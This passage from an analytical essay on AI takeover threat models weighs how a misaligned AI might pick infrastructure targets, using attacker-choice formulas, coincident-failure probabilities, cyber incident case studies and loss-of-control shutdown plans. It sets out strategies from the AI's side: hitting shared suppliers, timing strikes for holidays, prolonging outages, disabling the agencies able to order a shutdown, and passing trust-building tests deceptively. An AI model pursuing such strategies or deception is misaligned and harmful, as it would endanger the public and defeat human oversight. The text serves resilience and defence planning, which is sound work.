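This is probably the strongest reason to expect an AI under close supervision to ignore small targets. It applies much less to an AI that has already escaped its developer's control, or that could pass off its attack as an accident or the work of human criminals, because such an AI could practise on small towns with less risk.

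### The pull of a shared supplier

The most consequential target may be a company that few people deal with directly. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee of the US Federal Reserve model an attacker choosing between a supplier that many institutions share and a single institution on the edge of the system. They have in mind banks whose AI agents run on the same underlying model, but their result applies equally to a cloud region or any other shared service.

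These are the terms of the model:

- K is the number of institutions that depend on the supplier.
- M is the harm to each of them if the supplier fails.
- v is the harm from a successful attack on the single institution.
- λ (lambda) is how much the attacker values a unit of harm.
- c_c is the cost of attacking the supplier, which rises with the supplier's security.
- Π_c is the penalty the attacker expects for attacking the supplier, such as being identified and punished.
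- c_i is the cost of attacking the single institution, where the penalty is small enough to ignore.

Attacking the supplier is worth λMK − c_c − Π_c, and attacking the single institution is worth λv − c_i. Only the first of these amounts grows with K, so the supplier becomes the better target once

K > (c_c + Π_c − c_i + λv) / (λM).

Let M = 1, v = 5, c_c = 20, Π_c = 10 and c_i = 1. The threshold is 34 dependents for an attacker with λ = 1. For an attacker that values harm ten times as much, it is 7.9, so eight dependents are enough. As λ grows, the costs and the penalty matter less, and the threshold falls towards v/M = 5. Nagaraj and Lee's own illustration shows the same pattern, with a threshold of 35.8 for an attacker seeking profit and 4.7 for one seeking disruption.

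The formula also shows which precautions work against which attackers.

| Change | Threshold, λ = 1 | Threshold, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 7.9 |
| Attacker no longer fears a penalty | 24 | 6.9 |
| Supplier costs twice as much to attack | 54 | 9.9 |
| Each customer suffers half as much harm | 68 | 15.8 |

Making the supplier harder to attack does much to deter the attacker with λ = 1 but raises the other attacker's threshold by only two customers. Halving the harm to each customer, as better fallback among them would do, doubles the threshold for both attackers, assuming the single institution on the edge stays as vulnerable as before. In this model, the attacker gains the sum of the harm to all the customers, so an improvement at any of them makes the supplier a less attractive target. Average readiness therefore matters when the target is a shared supplier, though it is almost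 useless as a guide under the weakest-link rule.

Nagaraj and Lee also let the attacker choose how hard to try. If the cost of an attack rises with the square of its chance of success, the attacker does best by choosing a chance of success proportional to the supplier's number of customers, up to 100%. With the values they use, a supplier with 100 customers faces a 5% chance of a successful attack, and one with 200 customers faces 10%. Each new customer raises the risk for the existing ones. Individual customers have little reason to consider this when they sign the contract, and none can secure the supplier on its own.

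All the parameters are illustrative. Nobody knows the λ of a misaligned AI, but the large cloud companies have so many customers that the formula would pick them as targets under almost any plausible values. The cost of a successful attack may not stay fixed as the number of customers grows, though, because a large supplier can afford far better security than a small one. If the cost of attacking a supplier rose by more than λM for each new customer, gaining customers would make it a less attractive target. The table suggests that raising the cost this quickly is easier against a thief than against an adversary that mainly wants to do harm.

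### What past attacks can't tell us

Most known cyberattacks have done limited damage to individual victims. Nagaraj and Lee argue that this is weak evidence against the view that an adversary would pick the most consequential target, because most attackers so far have wanted money. A criminal gang can collect a ransom from a small company without bringing down a cloud provider and attracting the attention of several governments. An adversary that wants the damage itself may choose differently.

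The theorem on this point uses *expected shortfall*, the average loss in some worst share of cases. Suppose that 5% of attackers want to disrupt the system, that 80% of their attacks on the shared supplier succeed and cause a loss of 10, and that every other case causes a smaller loss. Supplier disasters then make up the worst 4% of all cases, so the expected shortfall over that 4% is exactly 10, however the profit-seeking attackers behave. In the simulation, the average over the worst 5%, which includes a few ordinary losses, is 8.27.

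The mathematics is simple and depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack on the supplier is always worse than anything else. If that is true, the worst cases must be attacks on the supplier. The more useful point is that collecting data on more of the usual incidents would give a better picture of profit-seeking attackers but reveal little about the rare attacker, because that attacker may leave no record until its attack succeeds.

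This argument also limits the case for the view. If the record contains no evidence about harm-seeking attackers, it can't show that they prefer suppliers. And an AI that sought money or computing power to grow might behave like a criminal gang for years.

### Accidents at shared suppliers

Accidents at least show how far the damage can reach. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but staff still had to repair many of the crashed machines one at a time.

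Airlines were among the worst affected, and they recovered at very different speeds. American Airlines was running close to normally by the next day, and United took a couple of days longer. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling software couldn't catch up with the backlog of changes. Delta put the cost at around $500 million and blamed CrowdStrike, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's own systems and handling of the recovery. Recovery speed probably depended on both how many vital machines each airline lost and how well it could work without them.

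Cloud services have failed in similar ways. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services disrupted banks, shops, games and messaging apps for much of a day. Amazon traced it to the automated system that maintains internet addresses for one of its databases. The system had left an address record empty and couldn't repair it, so engineers had to fix it by hand. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many users for several hours. A company that keeps a second AI provider as its fallback may therefore find that both rely on the same network.

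In Nagaraj and Lee's terms, these accidents were shocks whose timing was unrelated to the victims' weaknesses. An adversary could have waited for a holiday weekend, and withdrawing the update wouldn't have helped. The accidents show that one supplier's failure can reach thousands of institutions at once, but they provide much less evidence about how hard it would be to cause such a failure on purpose.

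### How weak institutions still matter

A defender of the weakest-link view could point out that Delta, American and United all faced the same faulty update and each had to rely on its own fallback. Passengers of the least-ready airline suffered longest. So even if the AI attacks a supplier, uneven readiness among the customers determines who gets hurt and for how long.

That is true, but the weakest-link rule still doesn't hold. Delta's cancellations didn't ground American's flights, and the total harm was the sum of the harm at each airline. To stop all air travel, an AI would also have had to outlast the better-prepared airlines.

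The other reply is that a weak minor institution can be the way into a major one. In 2013 criminals got into the network of the American retailer Target with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and took about 40 million customers' card numbers. The contractor would have ranked very low on any list of consequential targets.

The Target breach depended on how well the contractor guarded its passwords. The contractor's ability to keep working without computers was irrelevant, so improving it would not have helped Target. Poor security and poor fallback may often go together, since small budgets lead to both, but a firm can have one without the other.

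A weak institution's fallback matters to a major institution that depends on its output. If a small chemical works with two days of fallback supplies the chlorine for the city of 2 million, stopping the works could eventually stop the city's water. Powell's rule can handle this case, because the works is then worth almost as much to the attacker as the city's own plant and should be defended accordingly. But the defender has to know about the connection. A government that ranked sites by the number of people they serve directly would put the works near the bottom of its list, while an AI that had read the city's purchasing records would rank it higher.

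## The case that a single failure can be absorbed, and how far failures spread

Institutions often fail without bringing down the rest of society. Braham's water plant stopped for nearly two hours, and the rest of Minnesota carried on. Delta cancelled flights for five days while other airlines kept flying. If that is the usual pattern, an AI trying to take control from people would gain little from one failure, however well it chose the target. It would have to disable many institutions at once and keep them down long enough to prevent recovery.

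Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a general case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Following Marchant and Stevens, they define resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm. They want governments to act in advance so that shocks cause less frequent and less severe harm. The main defences against a misaligned AI would then be outside the model, in the places where it would have to act. They would include better-protected infrastructure, stronger cybersecurity and the existing controls on financial decisions. Human attackers face the same defences, so the money isn't wasted if no AI ever attacks.

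Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They argue that an AI would have to prove itself in less important jobs before anyone trusted it with an important one, and that a system that badly misread its instructions would fail early. Christiano's influence-seeking system would pass those tests in order to gain trust. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and they expect advances in AI to help people detect it. If they are wrong, the defences outside the model matter even more.

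They don't estimate how many institutions an AI would have to bring down, but the threshold rule shows how much that number matters.

### Five lapses on the same day

Suppose again that 20 institutions are each unready on 5% of days, independently of one another. At least one is unready on 64% of days. But if society is in serious trouble only when five or more go down together, the AI needs a day on which at least five are unready. The chance of that is

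1 − Σ C(20, k) · 0.05^k · 0.95^(20−k), summed from k = 0 to k = 4,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k institutions out of 20. It comes to about 0.26%, or roughly one day in 390.

| Institutions that must be unready together | Share of days | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | less than 2 days |
| 2 | 26% | 4 days |
| 3 | 7.5% | 13 days |
| 4 | 1.6% | 63 days |
| 5 | 0.26% | 390 days |
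| 6 | 0.03% | more than 8 years |

Average readiness is a much better guide here than under the weakest-link rule. If every institution halved its unready days to 2.5%, five would be unready on the same day only about once in 9,000 days. If unready days doubled to 10% at every institution, this would happen one day in 23.

Uneven readiness can help. If all the unready days belong to one institution, an AI that needs five failures never has an opportunity to strike. But if at least five institutions are permanently unready, the AI could strike at any time.

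### Waiting for a bad week

An AI that can wait regains much of the opportunity. If each day is independent, the chance of at least one day with five lapses is 61% over a year and 94% over three years. Longer lapses make the wait longer. If each institution's state changes only once a week, the average wait rises from 390 days to 390 weeks, about seven and a half years, though each opening then lasts a week.

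A shared cause of unreadiness makes a larger difference. Suppose that on one day in ten, during holidays or a flu outbreak, each institution's chance of being unready rises to 30%, and that on other days it falls to 2.2%, so that the average stays at 5%. Five or more institutions are then unready at once on 7.6% of days, about 30 times as often as before. The AI can also find the holidays by checking a calendar.

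An attacking AI might be able to create a common cause of failure across institutions. In *SoK*, a review of how advanced AI changes the security of critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn that tampering with AI models, data or update channels can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same failure.

### What the first strike gives away

The five institutions don't have to be unready on the same day if the AI can make outages last. Suppose it can keep any unready institution down for a month. Over 30 days, each institution has a 79% chance of being unready on at least one day, so about 16 of the 20 would be vulnerable at some point. The AI could take down five of them one at a time and still reach the threshold, because the earlier outages would continue while it caused the later ones.

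The main obstacle to this plan is that the first strike warns the other targets. Owners who hear of it can cancel leave, change passwords and disconnect equipment, and investigators can start looking for the culprit. An AI that begins with a minor target therefore loses the advantage of surprise and gains little. The warning helps more if it spreads quickly and if someone recognises the first failure as an attack.

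A campaign in Poland gives some idea of how quickly investigators can share what they learn from an attack. On 29 December 2025 attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, concluded in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) that the aim was purely destructive. The report came out a month after the attacks and included rules that other operators could use to detect the malware. In August, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the same campaign had targeted a second heat and power plant through a private mobile data network, a route that investigators had not seen attackers use before. The investigation of the second plant took more than three months.

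Warnings this slow could still help against an adversary that attacks one plant a month, but not against an AI that struck every site in one morning, if it had the means.

The attackers also chose a period of snowstorms and low temperatures, yet electricity generation and heat supply continued. They managed only to disrupt communications, as Paganini (2026) reported in *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*. The case is good evidence that wind and solar farms can run for a while without their communications links, which is a kind of fallback readiness. But because the farms kept generating, the Polish grid never had to do without them, so the case provides little evidence about what would happen if 30 power stations stopped.

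### Making it easier to switch things off

Fallback readiness would also matter if people had to shut systems down themselves to stop an AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a plan for incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Responders would first contain the AI by cutting off what it depends on, such as data centres, networks and electricity. They would then remove the threat before restoring anything, because otherwise the AI could start again.

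Gruetzemacher sorts the measures by severity. The mildest affect at most a single data centre. The next level includes disconnecting networks and shutting down whole cloud regions. The most severe is an emergency shutdown of power and production, which could cut billions of people off from food, water and medical care.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can quickly reset, like those that halt trading when share prices plunge. Against a resisting AI, each measure would have to stay in place until responders verified that it was safe to lift. Institutions would need enough fallback to last through both the original attack and the hunt for the AI, and nobody knows how long that hunt would take.

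In this framework, resilience removes the routes by which an AI could make recovery impossible, for example by giving every large power plant a physical shutdown switch that no remote intruder can bypass. It also makes shutdowns survivable, through food reserves, medical supplies and backup power. Leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable. An AI planning a takeover would then face more obstacles and a more credible threat of shutdown, which might deter it.

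A shutdown of this kind would hit ready and unready institutions alike. The total harm would be roughly the sum of what each suffered, so improving almost any institution's fallback would make the shutdown easier to order. A few very unprepared institutions could still have a disproportionate influence on that decision. A minister might accept two weeks of cancelled appointments and slow payments but refuse to cut the power to hospitals whose generators run for two days.

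The argument is plausible but untested, and Gruetzemacher offers no data on how leaders would respond. Deterrence works only on an AI that expects to do better by waiting, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a system that knows its developers will soon replace it may take large risks. The framework also leaves out how people would detect and verify such an incident, which they would need to do for leaders to order a shutdown in time.

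A more serious objection to the claim that an AI must disable many institutions is that it might need to disable only the ones that could stop it. If only three agencies have the authority and equipment to order a national shutdown, an AI would have to disable at most three to prevent that order, however many waterworks can run by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to spread control of AI among many regulators and users, partly because central control creates single points of failure. They concede that some policies they favour, such as open release of models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to contain.

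### The hospitals next door

The threshold calculation also assumes that institutions fail independently. If one failure causes others, the AI needs fewer strikes than calculated.

On 1 May 2021 ransomware, which locks up an organisation's data until the victim pays, hit a health system in San Diego County whose four hospitals accounted for about a quarter of the region's acute inpatient discharges. For four weeks, staff used paper records and ambulances took patients elsewhere. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined 19,857 visits to two emergency departments in a neighbouring system that the ransomware had not infected, comparing the four weeks before, during and after the disruption.

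| At the two neighbouring departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment area | 21 min | 31 min | 23 min |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

Ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, and the number of patients who gave up waiting more than doubled, but the departments kept working. They saw twice as many strokes, yet the median time from arrival to a brain scan was 18 minutes, compared with 19 before the attack. Readmissions within 30 days and repeat visits within a week did not change significantly either.

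The study had no comparison group of distant hospitals, and daily visits stayed high after the attacked system recovered, so part of the increase in visits may have had another cause. The rise in ambulance arrivals is easier to attribute to the attack, because arrivals afterwards did not differ significantly from those before it. Harm clearly spread to neighbouring hospitals, but as extra work that they could mostly handle. The study can't show what would have happened if a second system had gone down in the same month.

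A short attack may be bearable even when it hits many hospitals. WannaCry, a computer virus, infected more than 80 British hospitals in 2017. Dameff and colleagues cite an analysis that found no difference in mortality that week, but the attack was halted in less than 24 hours.

### Customers with nowhere else to go

Harm can also spread through supply chains. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, destructive software disguised as ransomware, through an accounting program that Ukrainian firms used for tax reporting. It reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identified eight large listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, and used a database of almost a million business relationships to find their customers and suppliers.

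The eight companies reported costs of about $1.8 billion. By a conservative estimate, their customers lost $7.3 billion, four times as much. The losses were concentrated among customers who had few alternative suppliers or bought specialised goods and services.

The harm seems to have spread no further. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the eight companies' own suppliers, or on the customers of the affected customers. Cash reserves and bank credit helped the affected customers maintain employment and investment. After the attack, they also became more likely to find alternative suppliers. But the study leaves out Ukrainian firms, government agencies and hospitals, so it provides little evidence about how far the harm spread in Ukraine, which suffered most.

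The companies' own fallbacks probably limited the damage. The shipping company Maersk took ten days to reinstall 45,000 computers, but its volume fell by only 20% in that time because staff handled the remaining 80% by hand. The advertising company WPP lost about $15 million, the least of the eight, partly because its computer systems were not fully integrated.

Customers had a harder time when they couldn't switch. The American company Change Healthcare carries insurance claims and payments between insurers, pharmacies, hospitals and clinics. After a ransomware attack in February 2024, it took its systems offline, and many providers went weeks without much of their usual income. In an American Hospital Association survey the following month, 94% of hospitals reported financial effects and 74% reported direct effects on patient care. WeLiveSecurity, a security company's blog, lists the attack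 among cases where trouble at one vendor spread across a whole sector.

The survey is better evidence of how widely the harm spread than of how severe it was, because it counted any reported effect and the association had an interest in getting help for its members. Many providers got through on savings, loans and advance payments from the government and from Change Healthcare's parent company. Money could fill the gap because clinics could still treat patients, and it would have helped less if they had run out of water.

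### A bank that receives but can't pay

In payments between banks, a single failure might be enough to cause widespread disruption. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, used records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, to simulate an attack on one of the five most active American banks. In the simulation, the bank can receive payments for a day but can't send any, so it drains money from the others. Eisenbach and colleagues counted another bank as impaired if its end-of-day reserves fell well below their recent average.

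Only 6% of the other institutions were impaired on average, but they held 38% of bank assets. Eisenbach and colleagues' published 2022 version puts that share at 31% of the network. If other banks respond by holding back payments, the total that fails to go through can exceed two and a half times America's daily GDP.

The failure of a single small bank would do much less damage. But the earlier version found that on 9% of days, some group of American banks with less than $10 billion in assets each could impair at least one of the largest institutions by failing together. Including branches of foreign banks below the same size raised this to 72% of days. The network therefore has something like a threshold for small-bank failures, while one failure among the largest banks is enough to cause widespread trouble.

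The simulated damage depends on when an attack happens and how long it lasts. An attacker that knew the worst date for a particular large bank could cause 38% more impairment than one without that knowledge. *When It Rains, It Pours*, a later study of market stress by Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025), estimated that an attack in late February or early March 2020, as the pandemic unsettled markets, would have had about 50% more impact than one at other times that year. If an attack lasted five days instead of one, the other banks' shortfall would grow from $160 billion to about $1.5 trillion.

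These estimates assume that nobody steps in. The simulated impact began to fall in the second week of March 2020, when the Federal Reserve put large amounts of money into the financial system. A central bank could do the same after an attack, but that would be harder if the attacker had corrupted the banks' records, because nobody would be sure who owed what. When the later study appeared, no cyberattack had had truly systemic consequences for American finance, though Eisenbach and colleagues cite research on a smaller attack in which the main patterns occurred.

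### Dividing the network

One response is to divide a network into parts so that a failure in one can't reach the rest. Theorem 5.14 in Nagaraj and Lee's work on AI agents in finance shows how much this helps.

Let β (beta) be the average number of further institutions that each failed institution brings down. If β is below 1, failures die out. If it is above 1, a failure that starts in the well-connected core of the network reaches a share S of all the institutions, where

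S = 1 − e^(−βS).

For β = 1.5, S is about 58%. An accident at a random institution starts in the core only 58% of the time, so it reaches 34% of the network on average, while an attacker that can pick its starting point reaches 58% every time. A network with β below 1 isn't entirely safe, because an attacker may be able to make the failure more contagious. If β is 0.8, a 25% increase in transmission would bring it to 1.

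If the network is divided into *m* equal parts with no connections between them, a failure that starts in one part can reach at most S/m of the whole. But an attacker with entry points in *s* parts can reach s × S/m, and with an entry point in every part it can again reach S.

| Entry points, β = 1.5 | Undivided network | Ten isolated parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 58% | 29% |
| 10, one in each part | 58% | 58% |

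Dividing the network makes more work for the attacker, which now needs ten ways in. How much more depends on how separate the parts are. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the parts need separate login details, separate systems for checking identity and separate supply chains. If ten utilities have no network connections with one another but the same contractor can log in to all of them, an attacker that steals the contractor's password can get into all ten.

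The theorem also assumes that every connection spreads harm, but some connections help institutions absorb it. The ambulances that crowded San Diego's other emergency departments carried patients who would otherwise have had nowhere to go. Hospitals have good reason to separate their computer networks, but if they also refused one another's patients, a failure that inconveniences many people would be disastrous for some.

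### What makes one failure enough

Strict weakest links, where one member's failure makes every other member fail, are rare in this evidence. The clearest example is within a single company, where a large multinational with one tightly connected computer network could lose much of its worldwide operation because of an infection at a Ukrainian subsidiary. Institutions that trust one another's logins are exposed in the same way.

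More often, a single failure spreads widely only if it hits certain institutions, such as one of the largest banks, Change Healthcare, or the maker of a specialised part that nobody else can supply quickly.

Groups of hospitals, airlines or power stations behave more like a threshold, because the remaining members can do much of a missing member's work. Grid operators normally plan to survive the loss of any single large power station or line. In August 2003, though, a software fault disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room, and operators did not notice they were losing one line after another. The resulting blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Small-town waterworks fit neither rule if no pipes connect them, because the total harm is the sum of the harm from each failure.

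These cases differ mainly in whether somebody else can supply the missing service before the users run out of time. A sector can therefore move from one rule to the other without any change in its computers. Suppose four equal hospital groups serve a region and each runs at 70% of capacity. If one closes, the other three can take its patients by running at 93%, and it takes two closures to overwhelm them. If all four run at 95% to save money, a single closure would require the others to run at 127%, so losing only the least-prepared group would overwhelm the rest.

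## How uneven fallback readiness is in practice

The earlier examples used invented utilities that could run by hand for two, nine or 14 days. American regulators don't seem to collect this figure for real utilities. They collect plenty of information about passwords, software and paperwork, but this has more to do with how easily an intruder could get in than with how long staff could run the utility by hand afterwards.

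### What inspectors have found at American water utilities

US federal law requires community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, and to write an emergency plan. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees drinking water, announced that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic parts of this law. Some had never changed default passwords or still let former employees log in. The national violation rate may be lower if inspectors went first to the utilities that worried them most.

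The agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, then scanned the public-facing networks of 1,062 drinking water systems that each serve at least 50,000 people. Evans (2024), in *Cybersecurity Concerns Related to Drinking Water Systems*, reported critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of them.

| Result of the scan, October 2024 | Systems | People served | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical or high-risk weaknesses | 97 | 26.6 million | 274,000 |
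| Lesser weaknesses, with open portals visible from outside | 211 | 82.7 million | 392,000 |
| Neither | 754 | about 84 million | 111,000 |

The systems with weaknesses were much larger on average than those without. Large utilities have more computers online where a scan could find a weakness, so the result doesn't show that they are worse run. It also doesn't support the common assumption that the smallest utility is always the easiest to break into.

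The scan covered about 2% of the country's community water systems and about 60% of their customers. That coverage is good if an AI attacks the most consequential target, but very poor if it looks for the least-ready one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), 81% of community systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and for them the risk assessment and emergency plan are voluntary. These roughly 40,000 systems supply only 7% of customers.

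Even the larger systems certify their own plans. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Met 2018 Water Security Requirements but Needs to Improve Oversight* (2022) found that 19% of these systems, serving 40 million people, had not done so. It also criticised the EPA for not reviewing the quality of certified plans. A certificate therefore shows that a utility has a plan, but not whether its staff could follow it outside working hours.

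There has been some progress since. In October 2024, Censys found just under 400 water-system control screens on the public internet, 40 of which needed no password. Virginia Wright told Congress that fewer than 6% were still open by May 2025 (*Testimony of Virginia Wright*, 2026). The EPA told Fox News that since fiscal year 2025 it has found more than 900 vulnerabilities in over 650 water systems and helped fix about 700 (cited in RedState, *IT Breach at New Colorado Water System Adds to 100-Plus U.S. Utility*, 2026).

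Many systems remained exposed after these repairs. Attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems in July 2026, according to a CISA count reported in eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026). The total may well be higher. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Hinchman (2026) testified for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that nobody knows the full scope of such incidents because national reporting rules are still being developed.

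### Staff and money

Arkansas City, Kansas, has fewer than 12,000 residents and one information technology employee. In September 2024 the screens that staff used to control the water plant went black and a ransom note appeared. The city disconnected the plant from the internet and ran it by hand, and the water supply was never affected.

City officials told state lawmakers that the recovery still cost $60,000 in forensic and legal fees and $105,000 in replacement equipment, plus overtime, according to HPPR's *Kansas lawmakers hear about efforts to secure utilities as national systems face*. That is more than $13 per resident, and the same bill would be about $206 per resident in a town of 800.

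At the same hearing, the Kansas City Board of Public Utilities reported 43 people in its IT department. It has 67,000 electricity customers and 55,000 water customers, so it needs more staff than Arkansas City does. But a per-customer comparison doesn't show whether anyone will be on duty when an emergency happens. One person working 40 hours a week is on duty for less than a quarter of the week, while a department of 43 can cover every night, even when two people are ill.

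The Kansas City utility has a separate group of eight security specialists for its generators and its dealings with the energy markets, where federal and regional rules apply. Electricity also gets more federal help than water. The US Department of Energy's cybersecurity and emergency office receives roughly $200 million a year, according to *Written Testimony of Nicole Tisdale* (2026), while four agencies share the money for water. Tisdale, who campaigns for more support for rural utilities, adds that security tools cost small communities three to five times as much per person as large ones.

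Money doesn't explain all of the variation. The Water Sector Cybersecurity Task Force (2025) distinguished utilities that can barely afford basic measures from those that have the resources but may put ageing pipes first. AWWA's *Cybersecurity a top priority for utilities, report finds* (2025) describes a 2025 industry survey in which a quarter of small systems reported limited ability to apply security controls. This suggests that many small systems manage reasonably well, but the survey answers are self-assessments that nobody checked.

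### How long people have managed by hand

Some well-documented attacks give a rough idea of how long institutions have worked without their usual systems. A dash means the accounts used here give no figure.

| Institution | Time without normal systems | Service during that time | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braham water plant, 2026 | 90 minutes | Tower kept supplying water | — |
| Minot water plant, 2026 | 16 hours of manual readings | Normal | — |
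| Arkansas City water plant, 2024 | — | Normal | $165,000 plus overtime |
| Three Ukrainian power distributors, 2015 | Months of limited remote control | Power back within about six hours | — |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Weeks | From normal to almost nothing, by division | 550–650 million kroner in half a year |
| University of Vermont Medical Center, 2020 | About four weeks without electronic records | Reduced | About $65 million |

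Braham's success owed a lot to its water tower. The tower usually holds about two days' supply, so residents never lost water while staff restored a backup, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants in Response to U.S* (2026). A full tower is a fallback that doesn't depend on training or on keeping experienced staff, but it eventually runs out. If the outage had lasted a week, the town would have needed someone who could run the well and the plant by hand. The actual outage lasted 90 minutes, so it didn't test whether anyone could.

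Minot, North Dakota, had a longer test after a ransomware attack on 14 March 2026. Operators read gauges by hand for 16 hours while they removed the infected control system, and the city then took more than two weeks to set up a new server. National Law Review's *Water Treatment Facility Downed with Ransomware Attack* (2026) reports that about 80,000 people use the water, and they noticed no difference in supply or quality. This is encouraging, but 16 hours is far short of the weeks or months that operators should now prepare for under federal guidance.

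Manual operation also kept most of the Minnesota utilities going in July 2026. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain all kept running this way. The results were worse in Clayton County, Georgia, where a pumping station failure lowered the water pressure so much that officials told residents to boil their water. Báo Mới's *Tin tặc nhắm vào hơn 100 cơ sở cấp nước Mỹ* reports this from a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank.

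The clearest official evidence that fallback made a difference is one sentence in the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). It lists four factors that determined how much each victim suffered: the ability to switch to manual operation, the model of the controller, its function, and whether it ran equipment or only monitored it. The agencies give no figures, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the difference between Clayton County and Plymouth came from preparation and how much from which device the attackers reached.

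### Power lines and aluminium

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and remotely opened circuit breakers while the operators watched. Ivanov (2026), in *The Open Tap*, reports that the attack affected 30 substations and left 225,000 people without power. The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours.

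Power returned quickly, but the companies could not simply switch remote control back on, because the attackers had also destroyed the software in devices that carried commands to the substations. Zetter (2016), in *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid*, reported that workers were still operating breakers by hand more than two months later. She added that many American power systems lack this kind of manual backup. If she is right, a richer and more automated grid might have been harder to break into but slower to recover.

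American grid operators get more practice than water utilities. Every year, energy companies defend a physical copy of real equipment against simulated attacks in an exercise called Liberty Eclipse, and Wright testified that the water sector has nothing equivalent. But the federal cybersecurity standards for electricity apply to the large interconnected network, and the attackers in Ukraine struck local distributors. So even in a sector with strict rules, the companies that would have to send out crews may face the fewest requirements.

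The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro shows how much readiness can vary under a single owner. Ransomware spread through its worldwide network on 19 March 2019, and the company refused to pay. Its smelters and power stations kept running close to normally, with more manual work. A week later, the division that makes shaped aluminium parts was producing at 70–80% of its usual rate overall, but its windows and façades unit had almost stopped.

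The divisions that fared badly depended more on information than on manual labour. A smelter makes the same metal every day, while a plant that presses aluminium into thousands of shapes has to know what each customer ordered. Staff worked from printed orders, and at some sites retired workers came back to help run production without computers. A company can't count on their help for long, because each year fewer of its retirees will have ever worked that way.

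### Hospitals on paper

A ransomware attack in October 2020 left the University of Vermont Medical Center without electronic patient records for about four weeks. The hospital also lost its internet and phone connections, and staff bought walkie-talkies from a local shop. Stephen Leffler, the hospital's president, later told Congress that the attack had cost about $65 million and had been harder to deal with than the pandemic. Younger doctors had never used paper charts and had to learn during the emergency.

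Revenue lost from patients the hospital doesn't treat can make up most of the cost of such an attack. Scripps Health, a San Diego system whose ambulances were diverted to neighbouring hospitals for four weeks in 2021, put its losses at about $113 million, including some $92 million in lost revenue. Arkansas City never stopped selling water, so its costs were almost entirely for repairs and advice. An institution's losses beyond the repair bill are therefore a crude measure of how far its service fell, although this data is usually collected by insurers and accountants rather than safety inspectors.

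*Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) measured the fall in service more directly, using US Medicare records. Hospitals hit by ransomware treated roughly a fifth fewer patients in the first week, and deaths rose among patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. The deaths suggest that the number of patients treated is an incomplete measure of service, since that number stayed fairly high.

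Hospitals have written procedures for working without computers. *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2018) examined 80,381 patient safety reports from one American health system and found 76 about downtime. In 46% of those, staff had not followed the procedures or had none to follow. The sample is small, and the true failure rate is probably lower because people file safety reports when something has gone wrong. But this is one of the few studies to look at whether a fallback worked rather than whether it existed.

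Readiness for one kind of failure also gives little protection against another. The security specialist Joshua Corman said that a hospital can't function for more than two to four hours without water (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has US officials on*). If Corman is right, a hospital that survived a month on paper records might have to close within hours if its water utility's pumps failed.

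### Banks

Banks have the most money to spend. JPMorgan Chase announced in 2019 that it had more than 3,000 people working on cybersecurity and spent nearly $600 million a year on it, three times the yearly budget Tisdale cites for the Energy Department office that covers the whole American energy sector. A small bank has nothing comparable and often rents its main computer system from a supplier that serves hundreds of others, so how long it can operate after a failure depends partly on that supplier.

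Financial supervisors also come closer than most to testing fallback itself. In 2024 the European Central Bank asked 109 banks to assume that an attack had already beaten their defences and damaged the databases of their core systems. The banks had to explain how they would respond and recover, and 28 of them had to carry out a real recovery test. The central bank concluded that the banks had plans in place but needed to improve them. It did not publish scores for individual banks, so attackers don't have a ranking to use, but outsiders also can't see how much readiness varies between banks.

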